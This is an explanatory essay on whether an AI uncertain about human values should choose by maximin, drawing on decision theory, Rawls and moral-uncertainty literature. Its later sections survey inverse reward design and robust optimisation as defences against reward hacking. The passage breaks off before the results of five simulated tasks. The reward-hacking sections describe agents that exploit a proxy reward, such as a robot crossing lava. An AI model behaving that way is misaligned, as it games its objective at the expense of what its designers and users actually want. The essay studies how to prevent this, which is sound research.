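# Should an AI that is unsure of human values maximise the worst case?

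## What is the maximin rule, and what is the AI uncertain about?

Maximin is a rule for making choices when the outcomes are uncertain. A person following it chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. The mathematician Abraham Wald introduced the rule to statistics around 1940, and it has since spread to economics, engineering and political philosophy. A newer use is for AI systems that have to act while unsure which of several plausible views of what is good, or of what people want, is correct. Such a system could score every option by each view and take the option whose lowest score is highest, though it might then miss most of the possible gains.

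### A river and three value models

Suppose an AI manages a river. Its options are to build a large dam, build a small one, repair the existing works or do nothing. In *Moral Uncertainty*, a book on how to act without knowing which moral theory is right, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) allow options to be single acts or whole plans, as long as they are mutually exclusive and together cover everything the decision-maker could do.

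The AI in this example knows how much power each dam would yield, whose fields would flood, and which fish would disappear, but it has no settled way to weigh these facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reserves the term "moral uncertainty" for this kind of doubt, which is about fundamental moral principles rather than morally relevant facts.

A value model is a moral theory, or a hypothesis about what people want, that gives each option a numerical score. The AI still finds three of them plausible. Welfare scores the options by gains in people's health and income, Consent by whether the people affected would agree to the change, and Nature by what happens to the river as a living system. The AI's credence in a value model is the probability it assigns to that model being right: 0.60 for Welfare, 0.38 for Consent and 0.02 for Nature. All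 three give doing nothing a score of zero, so an option's score is positive if it is better than leaving the river alone and negative if it is worse.

| Option | Welfare (0.60) | Consent (0.38) | Nature (0.02) | Expected choiceworthiness | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 100 | 10 | −50 | 62.8 | −50 |
| Small dam | 60 | 20 | −5 | 43.5 | −5 |
| Repair | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7.94 | 2 |
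| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MacAskill and colleagues call the strength of the reasons to choose an option its "choiceworthiness". An option's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its scores under each model, each multiplied by the credence in that model. For the large dam this is 0.60 × 100 + 0.38 × 10 + 0.02 × (−50), or 62.8, well above the other options. Maximin uses only the last column. Repair's lowest score is 2, compared with 0 for doing nothing, −5 for the small dam and −50 for the large one, so repair is the maximin choice.

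Changing the credences does little to close this gap. If the credence in Nature grows while those in Welfare and Consent keep their present ratio, the small dam overtakes the large one on expected choiceworthiness once Nature passes about 31 per cent, and repair comes first only above about 84 per cent. Maximin doesn't use credences, so it picks repair whether the credence in Nature is 84 per cent or one in a million. Both calculations make the large assumption that the three columns share a scale, so that 10 from Welfare and 10 from Consent mean the same amount.

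### Wald's game against nature

Wald came to the rule by asking what a statistician should do, rather than believe, when the data are inconclusive. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces his answer to a 1939 paper. Wald's statistician has a list of actions and a list of possible states of the world, and a loss function measures how bad each action is in each state. Risk is expected loss. Wald thought a statistician who has no probabilities for the states, or declines to use any, could reasonably choose the action whose largest risk is smallest. This rule is called minimax, and it becomes maximin when outcomes are measured as gains instead of losses.

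In 1945 Wald used John von Neumann's theory of two-person games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, to recast the problem as a game between the statistician and nature. ("Nature" here means the unknown state of the world, not the value model of that name.) In his 1950 book he granted that one can hardly say nature wishes to maximise anybody's risk, but called it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, drew on theorems about two-person games to prove that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared various criteria for playing such games by the axioms they satisfy.

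Sniedovich's tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin* gives an example with three alternatives and five scenarios. The first alternative has payoffs of 5, 4, 4, 6 and 9 across the scenarios, the second 8, 9, 7, 1 and 2, and the third 8, 8, 3, 7 and 5. Their lowest payoffs, which decision theorists call security levels, are 4, 1 and 3, so maximin selects the first. Under maximin, the decision-maker moves first and nature then responds with the worst scenario for that choice, so the worst scenario can differ between alternatives.

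When an AI has several value models, they take the place of the states in Wald's rule. The AI then chooses the option a that maximises the minimum over v of v(a), where v(a) is the score that value model v gives to option a. The value models included in this minimum are called the plausible set.

In a Wald-type model, as Sniedovich defines it, the decision-maker knows that the true state is somewhere on the list but has no idea which states are likelier than others. The AI on the river differs because it has credences. Wald reserved minimax for cases where prior probabilities do not exist or the statistician does not know them. Where they are known, Giocoli reports, he regarded the course with the lowest average risk as an optimum solution. On Wald's scheme, the AI would therefore choose the option with the lowest average risk and build the large dam. Anyone who wants it to repair the old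 works instead needs a reason that Wald did not supply, or a reason to distrust the credences.

Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on. Minimax regret, another related rule, looks at how far each option scores below the top-scoring option under each model, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. It goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In his 1951 review of Wald's book, he measured the loss from an act in a given state as the most that any act could have earned in that state, minus what the chosen act earned.

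### States, persons and value models

Wald took the minimum over states of the world. Other writers have taken it over persons, and the proposal for AI is to take it over value models. The arithmetic is the same in each case, so people can easily reuse an argument for one version to support another, even though it may not hold there.

Suppose the AI were certain of Welfare but unsure whether the coming decade will be wet or dry. The worst case for the large dam might be a drought that leaves the reservoir empty. Here the minimum is taken over possible states of the world. Only one of them will occur, and rainfall records help predict which. Much of the technical evidence about maximin concerns this kind of uncertainty. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training methods that aim for the highest expected return on the worst mix of levels, where a level is one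 variant of the training environment. The methods failed to produce agents that performed capably in any level. The paper attributes this to differences in the maximum return possible in each level, which leave the agent no incentive to raise its return anywhere above what the most limited levels allow. Applying this result to value models would require showing that their best available scores also differ, as they do in the river example, where Nature never goes above 2 and Welfare reaches 100.

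When the minimum is taken across people, the scores belong to people who all exist. A farmer whose land the reservoir covers loses it, whatever probabilities anyone assigned beforehand. Used this way, maximin is a standard of fair distribution, and its best-known defender is the political philosopher John Rawls. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) warned that this standard and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he set out to defend the standard without relying on the rule.

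The warning was needed partly because Rawls had connected the two himself. He had asked readers to imagine an "original position", in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will occupy, and he had them decide by maximin. He thus used a rule about uncertain states to help support a conclusion about persons. Harsanyi (1975), who had used the same device earlier, thought it was powerful but wrote in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that Rawls had spoiled it by giving the parties the wrong decision rule.

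Value models resemble states in some ways and persons in others, and it matters a good deal which resemblance one takes seriously. Yudkowsky, in *Moral uncertainty*, treats them as states. He says a morally uncertain AI has a utility function that takes different values in different possible worlds, as if eating cake were worth 8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy and 10 in worlds where he did not. Such an AI has a motive to find out which world it is in. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) treats them as persons. It takes the mathematics that economists use to combine the welfare of individuals, replaces each individual with an ethical theory, and weights the theories by credence.

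The two treatments also define credence differently. In Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, it is a degree of belief held by the agent or its designer, though they allow that a survey of the people concerned might supply the number. For Szabo and colleagues, it measures how far a given society advocates the theory. The 0.02 on Nature could therefore mean a 2 per cent chance that the river matters in its own right, or that 2 per cent of the public supports this view. The river example uses the first meaning, so there is a 98 per cent chance that the model that produced the large dam's −50 is mistaken and the figure corresponds to no wrong at all. Under the second meaning, the large dam would certainly override some people's convictions, so an appeal to fairness would concern actual people.

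Savage defended minimax as a rule for groups. He held that a single person always has some probabilities and so does not need the rule, but the members of a group may assign different probabilities to the same facts, and nobody has the standing to say whose should count. Minimax offers them a compromise that keeps "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion", in words Giocoli quotes, as small as possible. This is close to applying maximin across value models, but the opinions Savage considered belonged to different people, and three hypotheses inside one machine are not obviously a group.

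### From single choices to policies

The river table describes one decision, but an AI that runs the river for years needs a policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a policy as a map from everything observed so far to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. A reward function assigns a number to each step, based on the current state, the action taken and the next state. A policy's return is the expected sum of these rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. Here, each value model is a reward function, and the maximin policy is the one with the highest worst-case return across the plausible set of reward functions.

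Letting the AI choose its actions at random can change which policy is best under maximin. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions. Under one possible reward function the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, and under the other the numbers are reversed. A policy that always takes the same action has a worst case of zero. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each step earns one half per step on average whichever reward function is true, so it is the better choice under maximin. Randomising doesn't help in the river example, because repair is the only option with a worst case of 2 and any chance of doing something else lowers that score.

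*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the agent in such problems as assuming that the unknown reward function lies in a prescribed set. Someone has to decide which value models are plausible enough to include in that set, so an AI that applies maximin to values leaves part of the moral question to that person.

### Why the gap matters for a machine

A designer could try to avoid choosing between the two rules by deciding which ethical theory is right and building it in. Szabo and colleagues note that machine ethics has commonly implemented a single theory, but they object that moral disagreement runs deep within and between societies, and that people may refuse to endorse a machine that acts on one theory alone. Waiting is no better, since the hard moral questions will not be resolved any time soon and people have to act in the meantime, as MacAskill and colleagues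 point out. For the river AI, waiting is one of the four options, and it ranks below repair in all three value models.

At least one large developer has deliberately left the question open. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that "good values" does not mean a fixed set of correct values, and it generally favours judgment over strict decision procedures. In announcing the document, Anthropic asked for skill in real decisions "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". An AI using this kind of judgment must still choose when value models conflict. Over thousands of decisions, its choices will amount to giving the lowest-scoring model some particular weight, even if nobody has specified that weight.

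Scale makes that weight more important. A hundred human river managers would hold slightly different moral views, and their mistakes would partly offset one another. One AI running a hundred rivers would make the same choice on each. If the table held for every river, an AI that maximised expected choiceworthiness would build a hundred large dams, for a total of 10,000 by Welfare's scoring and −5,000 by Nature's. A maximin AI would repair a hundred sets of old works, for 1,000 and 200. The first AI would do grave damage a hundred times over if Nature is the right model, while the second would forgo nine-tenths of the achievable good if Welfare is. Records of how the projects performed would not reveal either mistake, because the dams would deliver the predicted power and kill the predicted fish whichever value model was correct.

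## Why might an AI be told to protect the worst-served value model?

The river AI gives up most of what it could achieve, as measured by Welfare, when it chooses repair over the large dam. Some people defend such choices as cautious, arguing that the credences may be little better than guesses, or that the possible wrong may be too grave to trade against ordinary gains. Others defend them as fair, arguing that an AI shouldn't put the whole burden of a decision on one value model or on the people who believe in it.

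### When the credences are only guesses

Nobody measured the 0.02 credence for Nature, and a different designer might have arrived at 0.05 or 0.20. No later observation would show who was right. An AI in this position could instead keep every set of credences it cannot rule out and judge each option by the set least favourable to that option.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives the standard mathematical form of this idea. It begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of black and red. A bettor chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. People tend to be indifferent between the two colours in either urn, yet they prefer betting on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this,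 because it would have to be below one half to make black a worse bet than in urn A, and above one half to make red a worse bet too.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about urn B to form one probability, so they consider a set of them and look at the lowest expected utility. Formally, the value of an act f is the minimum, over all probability distributions P in a set C, of the expected utility of f under P. With value models in place of states, the value of an option a becomes:

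V(a) = min over p in C of Σ p(v) × v(a)

Here p(v) is the credence in value model v, and v(a) is, as before, its score for the option.

This formula breaks the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory. Under that axiom, anyone who prefers f to g must also prefer a lottery between f and any third act h to the same lottery between g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h pays the same in every state, a weaker condition they call certainty-independence. Urn B shows why they weaken the axiom. Suppose someone thinks the number of black balls could be anything from 30 to 70, and values money in proportion to its amount. A bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of $30, but if this person tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, the expected value is $50 whatever the urn contains. The full axiom rules out this $20 gain, because under it a mixture of two equally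 good bets is never better than either one. Certainty-independence allows the gain because it covers only mixtures with constant payments, which cannot hedge a bet like this.

Gilboa and Schmeidler add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. They prove that a person's preferences satisfy these two axioms, along with some standard ones, exactly when that person maximises the minimum expected utility over some set C. Whether anyone *ought* to choose this way is disputed. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with critics that the literature on ambiguity aversion has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, and proposes that a rational chooser should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity.

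The theorem also doesn't specify how large C should be, and the river AI's choice depends almost entirely on this. If C has only one member, the formula gives ordinary expected choiceworthiness. If C contains every possible set of credences, the lowest expected score is the lowest score, and the formula gives maximin. The table below covers some cases in between. In each, the credence in Nature ranges from zero to the limit shown, while the credences in Welfare and Consent keep their present ratio.

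| Highest admissible credence in Nature | Large dam | Small dam | Repair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.1 | 34.6 | 6.8 | Large dam |
| 40% | 19.1 | 24.7 | 5.6 | Small dam |
| 90% | −38.5 | −0.1 | 2.6 | Repair |

As with a single credence, repair wins only if the range of credences for Nature extends above about 84 per cent. If the split between Welfare and Consent is also completely open, the small dam wins at first as the top of that range rises, and repair takes over at about 68 per cent. So a designer who can only place the credence in Nature between 1 and 10 per cent has good reason to distrust the figure of 0.02, but no reason yet to repair the old works. Doubt about credences leads to maximin only when the designer is close to total ignorance.

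### When the credences are sound but the stakes are uneven

Someone can also be cautious when they know the probabilities. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, calls this risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes, and distinguishes it from ambiguity aversion, which is a response to missing probabilities.

Buchak's example is a trip to the beach, worth 2 if the day is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. Suppose one forecast implies an expected utility of 4.7 and another implies 3.3. If the traveller cannot choose between the forecasts and is as averse to ambiguity as possible, the trip is worth 3.3. Suppose instead that the probabilities are known to be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the expected utility is 4. Buchak reaches the same figure by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements: a certain 2, a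 0.8 chance of 1 more, and a 0.4 chance of a further 3. A risk-avoidant person gives the chances of improvement less weight. If they square them, 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.4 becomes 0.16, and the trip is worth 3.12. Buchak calls this risk-weighted expected utility, and she thinks rationality allows many ways of shrinking or stretching the chances.

The same method works on the river table, with value models in place of weather. The large dam starts at −50, with a 0.98 chance of gaining 60 and a 0.60 chance of gaining another 90. Squaring the chances gives it about 40, compared with 33 for the small dam and 7 for repair. Cubing them puts the small dam narrowly ahead. For repair to win, the AI would have to raise each chance to roughly the 57th power, treating a 98 per cent chance as 32 per cent. Maximin is the extreme case, in which any chance short of certainty is treated as zero.

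Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that risk avoidance is a better foundation than ambiguity aversion for principles that stress the worst case, because it picks out the ethical facts that should matter to supporters of those principles. In practice, better evidence about the credences would remove ambiguity, but a risk-avoidant AI would remain cautious even then.

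It is less obvious whose attitude to risk the AI should adopt, since other people will live with the results. Buchak's rule, quoted in Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025), is to assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" when choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown. That is an argument for making an AI more careful with other people's lives than they might be themselves. But "within reason" presumably excludes the 57th power, and Buchak doesn't go that far herself. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, she recommends that climate policy put more weight on the worse consequences while still putting some on the better ones.

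### When is the worst case worth eliminating?

The price of caution is the main concern of Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. He considers regulators who can list the possible outcomes of a decision but cannot assign them probabilities, a situation named after the economist Frank Knight. One response is to treat all the outcomes as equally likely. Sunstein thinks this is arbitrary, because having no reason to favour one outcome is not a reason to think they have equal chances. (On the river, equal credences would favour the small dam.)

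Rawls set three conditions for using maximin. The chooser must have no probabilities, or only very unreliable ones, and must care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures. The rejected options must also have outcomes that one could hardly accept. Rawls thought the rule worked best when all three conditions held to a high degree, and he designed the original position so that they would. He did not offer maximin as a rule for every uncertain choice.

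Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, the second option looks much better. Sunstein worries that cases like this are too easy. People hardly need a theory to justify spending a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe, and in real policy disputes the sacrifice is rarely so small. He points out that eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

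He therefore proposes asking how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what would be lost by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but much less sense if nobody minds that difference and the extra 5 in the best case would be very valuable.

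In the river example, these questions separate two choices that maximin treats alike. Choosing repair over the large dam raises the lowest score from −50 to 2, which could justify a considerable sacrifice. Choosing repair over the small dam raises it only from −5 to 2, and lowers Welfare's score by 50 points and Consent's by 15. Sunstein's approach therefore favours the small dam, unless that seven-point gain represents something like preventing the loss of a species. He acknowledges that his approach requires the size of the differences between scores to be meaningful.

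The expense of guarding against worst cases also adds up. Sunstein imagines a society facing many potential catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of lesser but still very bad hazards whose probabilities are known, some as high as 90 per cent. If the society follows maximin, it may spend so much on one potential catastrophe that it has nothing left for the hazards that will almost certainly occur. An AI with many value models could similarly guard against a remote moral disaster while neglecting outcomes that are harmful under most of the models.

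Economists have often objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this objection for cases of pure Knightian uncertainty, because it assumes probabilities that nobody has in those cases. He accepts that the objection can succeed when the probabilities are known to lie in a low range, which is true for the river AI if its designer is confident that the credence in Nature is small. Harsanyi made a similar argument against Rawls. Earlier proofs showed that some precise forms of the precautionary principle conflict with other criteria for good decisions, and Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends these proofs to cases with deep uncertainty or with values that cannot be compared.

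### Rawls's argument from fairness

So far, the reason to protect the worst case has been that it might be the actual one. Rawls had another reason. His difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. Critics read it as the choice of an extremely risk-averse person who might turn out to be anyone in society. Rawls had already distinguished the principle from the rule of maximising the worst case under uncertainty, and he later denied that it rested on extreme risk aversion.

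To make the point, he compared the difference principle with a strong rival, which maximises average utility but guarantees everyone a decent minimum. His third condition for maximin no longer holds in this comparison, because the guarantee removes the outcomes that nobody could accept. He also set aside all arguments from probability and relied instead on publicity, reciprocity and stability. He asked whether citizens could openly justify the arrangement to one another, and whether the better-off and the worse-off would both have reason to keep supporting it.

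Caution behind the veil of ignorance might not lead to Rawls's principle, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that people who dislike ambiguity would have grounds for a kind of egalitarianism with a different logical form.

Rawls's argument for protecting the worst-off therefore depends on a relationship between people who share institutions and have to justify them to each other. Weithman stresses Rawls's more general claim that the right principle for regulating a thing "depends on the nature of that thing". Rawls used this claim against utilitarians. He denied that society could trade one person's losses for another's gains, as one person may sensibly accept a bad year in exchange for several good ones. Anyone who applies a principle for citizens to the value models inside a machine is reversing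 the utilitarians' step from one person to society, and needs to show that value models are enough like citizens.

### Can a value model have a complaint?

The farmer who loses his land to the large dam has a complaint whatever the AI's credences were. He can ask why he should bear this loss so that others can have cheaper electricity.

The large dam also scores very low under Nature, but it is hard to say who could complain on Nature's behalf. If Nature is the right model, the river or the creatures in it can complain that the AI has wronged them. But the AI wrongs no one merely by acting against a false theory. The complaint therefore depends on whether Nature is right, and the credence is supposed to measure the chance of that. This leads back to the arguments from caution, in which a credence of 2 per cent makes a great deal of difference.

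The analogy is weaker still when the value models are rival hypotheses about what one person wants. An AI assistant might be unsure whether its user would rather save money or save time. Protecting the hypothesis with the lowest score may be prudent, but it doesn't make the assistant fairer to anybody, because there is only one user.

A defender of the analogy could reply that value models have believers. Having a machine overrule Nature burdens people who hold it as a deep conviction, whether or not they are right. This is the best case for treating value models like persons, but it means the AI should measure the burden on people rather than how badly each model is served.

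Nature's −50 measures how bad the dam is for the river, not how badly the people who believe in Nature would fare. One of them might get a well-paid job at the dam and still think it should never have been built. Fairness to believers would require scores for how each person fares under each option, which the river table doesn't have. Some machine-learning researchers pursue a similar kind of fairness by training a model to do as well as possible for the worst-served group of people. A defence based on fairness to believers also gives no protection to a theory that nobody holds, even if it is true.

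### Finding the truth or settling a dispute

Whether the AI should treat people's opinions as evidence or try to be fair to the people who hold them depends on its task. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, starts with two easy cases. In the first, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. An AI planning their evening should treat their opinions as evidence, and if it already knows the cinema is closed, it need not give Alice's opinion any weight. In the second, Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. Neither is mistaken, so the AI should look for a holiday that is fair to both.

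Moral disagreement could belong with either case. Emma thinks she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty. Both would like the holiday, and both want to take it only if it is permissible, so they disagree about more than their preferences. Robinson describes three ways for an AI to handle this:

- A moral solution applies a moral theory or set of principles and largely ignores the details of the disagreement.
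- A compromise solution uses people's views as inputs to a fair procedure, such as a vote.
- An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence about what is right, typically by adjusting the AI's credences and then applying a rule for acting under uncertainty.

Maximin means something different in each kind of solution. It suits an epistemic solution poorly unless the evidence is close to worthless, because the AI would gather people's views, turn them into credences, and then use those credences only to decide which value models to consider. It has a clearer purpose in a compromise, where it limits how much any party can lose, but the parties are now people, and the AI needs to know what each of them stands to lose. In a moral solution, it becomes a principle of justice like Rawls's. People disagree about that principle too, so an AI that is unsure of its ethics should arguably include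 it as a fourth value model instead of using it to judge the other three.

Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest, because they either impose a contested theory or depend on agreement that may not exist. She finds that neither of the other two is better in general. For example, an epistemic solution that gives everyone's views equal weight might be as acceptable to people as a compromise, though neither can guarantee acceptance. People may also disagree about which kind of solution to use. The AI could apply a further method to that disagreement, and another to any disagreement about the method, but eventually it has to use some method without first resolving disagreement about it.

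Robinson proposes choosing the starting point by moral risk, which combines the chance of getting things morally wrong with how much is at stake. An option that every plausible theory permits carries very little moral risk, and repairing the old works may be such an option. Her proposal differs from maximin because the chance of error still counts. Moral risk also depends on the quality of the information. In her example, an AI that infers people's healthcare preferences from their Amazon purchases may run a greater moral risk than one that consults moral philosophers about the right to free healthcare, but better data could reverse the comparison.

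A designer might hope to avoid these questions by making the AI a neutral arbitrator between the people affected. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. Somebody still has to decide who has standing, how to measure their views and which procedure should combine them. On the river, that means deciding whether people downstream count, whether anyone represents the fish, and whether a fair procedure should protect the person who loses most or give more weight to the larger group.

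## How does an agent plan for the worst plausible reward function, and does it work?

Engineers who build maximin agents usually start from a narrower doubt than the river AI's. They worry that the designer may have left something out of the reward function, which the agent pursues exactly as written. This function is a proxy reward, standing in for the true reward that the designer has in mind. Reward hacking is when an agent scores well on the proxy through behaviour that is bad under the true reward. A maximin agent tries to avoid this by treating many possible true rewards as its value models and planning for the worst of them.

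### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of this approach. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt and grass, and she writes a reward function that favours short routes and dirt. The robot then meets lava. Alice's function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through it.

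Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. She chose it because it led to good behaviour in the settings she was thinking of, none of which contained lava. A function that heavily penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour in those settings, and so would one that rewarded it. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer Alice's exact function to either of these.

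To make this precise, they describe each path ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass. The reward for a path is w·φ(ξ), which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. If Alice's true weights are w*, the probability that she states the weights w̃ is:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average list of features the robot would produce in the training environment by pursuing w̃. Alice is more likely to state weights that lead to behaviour she would truly like, and β measures how reliably she does so. Bayes' rule combines this formula with a prior to give a posterior, the probability of each possible w* given what Alice wrote.

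Scaling the probabilities so that they add up to one is the hard part, because it requires comparing Alice's function with every other function she could have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to evaluate each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One compares her function with a finite sample of alternatives. The other applies a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, as if Alice had demonstrated the behaviour φ̃ herself β times. Both give the robot a set of weights drawn from the posterior, which is its plausible set.

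### From samples to a plan

If the robot chose the path with the highest average reward across the samples, it would behave as if it were certain of a single reward function, because a path's average reward equals its reward under the average weights. If the sampled weights for lava were spread evenly between −10 and 10, they would average zero, and the robot would cross lava whenever that was quicker. Someone who maximises expected value might accept this risk, provided the samples reflect the real chances.

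Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose its path by maximin over the sampled weights. Credences still have some influence, because an improbable set of weights may not appear in the sample. A value model with a credence of 2 per cent, like Nature in the river example, has an 18 per cent chance of appearing in 10 independent draws, 64 per cent in 50 and 98 per cent in 200. Maximin picks repair if Nature is in the sample and the small dam if it isn't, so the decision could depend on how many samples the designer was able to draw.

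The robot can take the worst case over a whole path or separately at each time step. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar kinds of ground. Under one sample, the first kind scores −10 and the second 0, and under another sample the scores are reversed. The path totals −10 under both samples, so its worst case over the whole path is −10. If the robot takes the worst score at each step, the total is −20, which is lower than the path's total under either sample.

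In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust than the whole-path version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because they had only a limited number of samples. The step-by-step version needs one sample that penalises lava and perhaps a different one that penalises some other terrain, whereas the whole-path version needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain. The step-by-step version therefore guards against a combination of penalties that may not match any single sample.

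Both versions also need a common reference point, since adding a constant to one sample's rewards can change which sample is worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried subtracting the reward of the initial state, the reward for the average features of the training behaviour, and a measure of how much reward was available across all paths. The second worked best and makes the robot fall back on behaviour like that seen in training, though they expect the best reference point to vary with the situation. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), lists similar options: the worst case per state, the worst case per trajectory, or a comparison with baseline features.

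### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of terrain squares. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They compared how often the robot entered lava squares when it used their method and when it took the proxy literally.

The task had four versions. In the first, the robot could recognise lava, but the proxy gave no reliable guidance about it. In the second, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain during training, but one then registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The last two versions were harder because the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Alice's proxy came from a regression on these numbers in one version, and from a classifier with categories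 only for dirt, grass and target in the other.

The maximin robot largely avoided lava in the first two versions, and did about as well with the raw numbers. Both it and the literal robot did worse with the classifier, which had to assign every lava square to one of the three familiar types. There was therefore a fair chance that at least one lava square would be labelled a target.

Lavaland is a favourable test for this kind of caution, because the only unfamiliar thing in it is deadly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it were unfamiliar. They also say the method needs a prior that gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, for example, there might be no way to weight those colours that described what Alice wanted.

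### All the rewards that correlate with the proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines the plausible set by a formula, so the set doesn't depend on samples. The paper builds on a definition of reward hacking from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses a reference policy, meaning an existing way of behaving, such as a policy trained to imitate human drivers. The correlation r measures how closely the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises a correlated proxy and gets less true reward than the reference policy.

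Liu and colleagues include in the plausible set every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is exactly r. They also fix the mean and standard deviation of these functions under the reference policy, which does not affect which policy is best. With the mean set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, the agent's problem is:

maximise over π the minimum over R of J(π, R)

Here π is a policy, R is a reward function in the set, and J(π, R) is the policy's discounted average reward under R. The reference policy scores zero under every R.

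This looks like a contest between the agent and an adversary who picks the reward function, but Liu and colleagues solve the adversary's half with algebra. Every reward function in the set consists of r times the proxy, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary cannot change the first part. For the remainder, it picks whatever most heavily penalises the ways in which the new policy differs from the reference policy. The policy's worst-case score is then:

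r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. It is the average of (r − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour, where r is how often a combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy divided by how often it occurs under the reference policy. Subtracting P² removes the part of the change that the proxy already accounts for.

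Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy has a P of 2 and a χ² of 5. Its worst-case score is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so it beats the reference policy under every reward in the set. A policy that earns the same proxy reward but departs further from the reference policy, with a χ² of 13, scores 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2. If r were 0.4, the first policy would score about −0.1.

Maximin over this set therefore amounts to pursuing the proxy with a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* had already proposed a similar method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. Liu and colleagues derive a different penalty strength and subtract P² inside the square root.

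They also prove that if the true reward is in the set, and the policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does, then its true improvement over the reference policy is at least the worst-case score. This guarantee rules out reward hacking only when that score is zero or more.

### Restricting the set to known features

A set this broad includes some odd reward functions, and guarding against them could make the agent too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version, Linear Max-Min, for designers who know which features matter but not how much. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, with no negative weights. For cars merging onto a motorway, the features might be speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles.

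The worst case here has no equally simple formula, so the algorithm calculates the worst weights numerically and trains the policy against them. Designers can use these weights to see which features make a policy most vulnerable. In the motorway task, the distance between vehicles had the highest worst-case weight for nearly every policy.

### Results in five simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues trained their agents on the proxy alone, with five random seeds, in five tasks:

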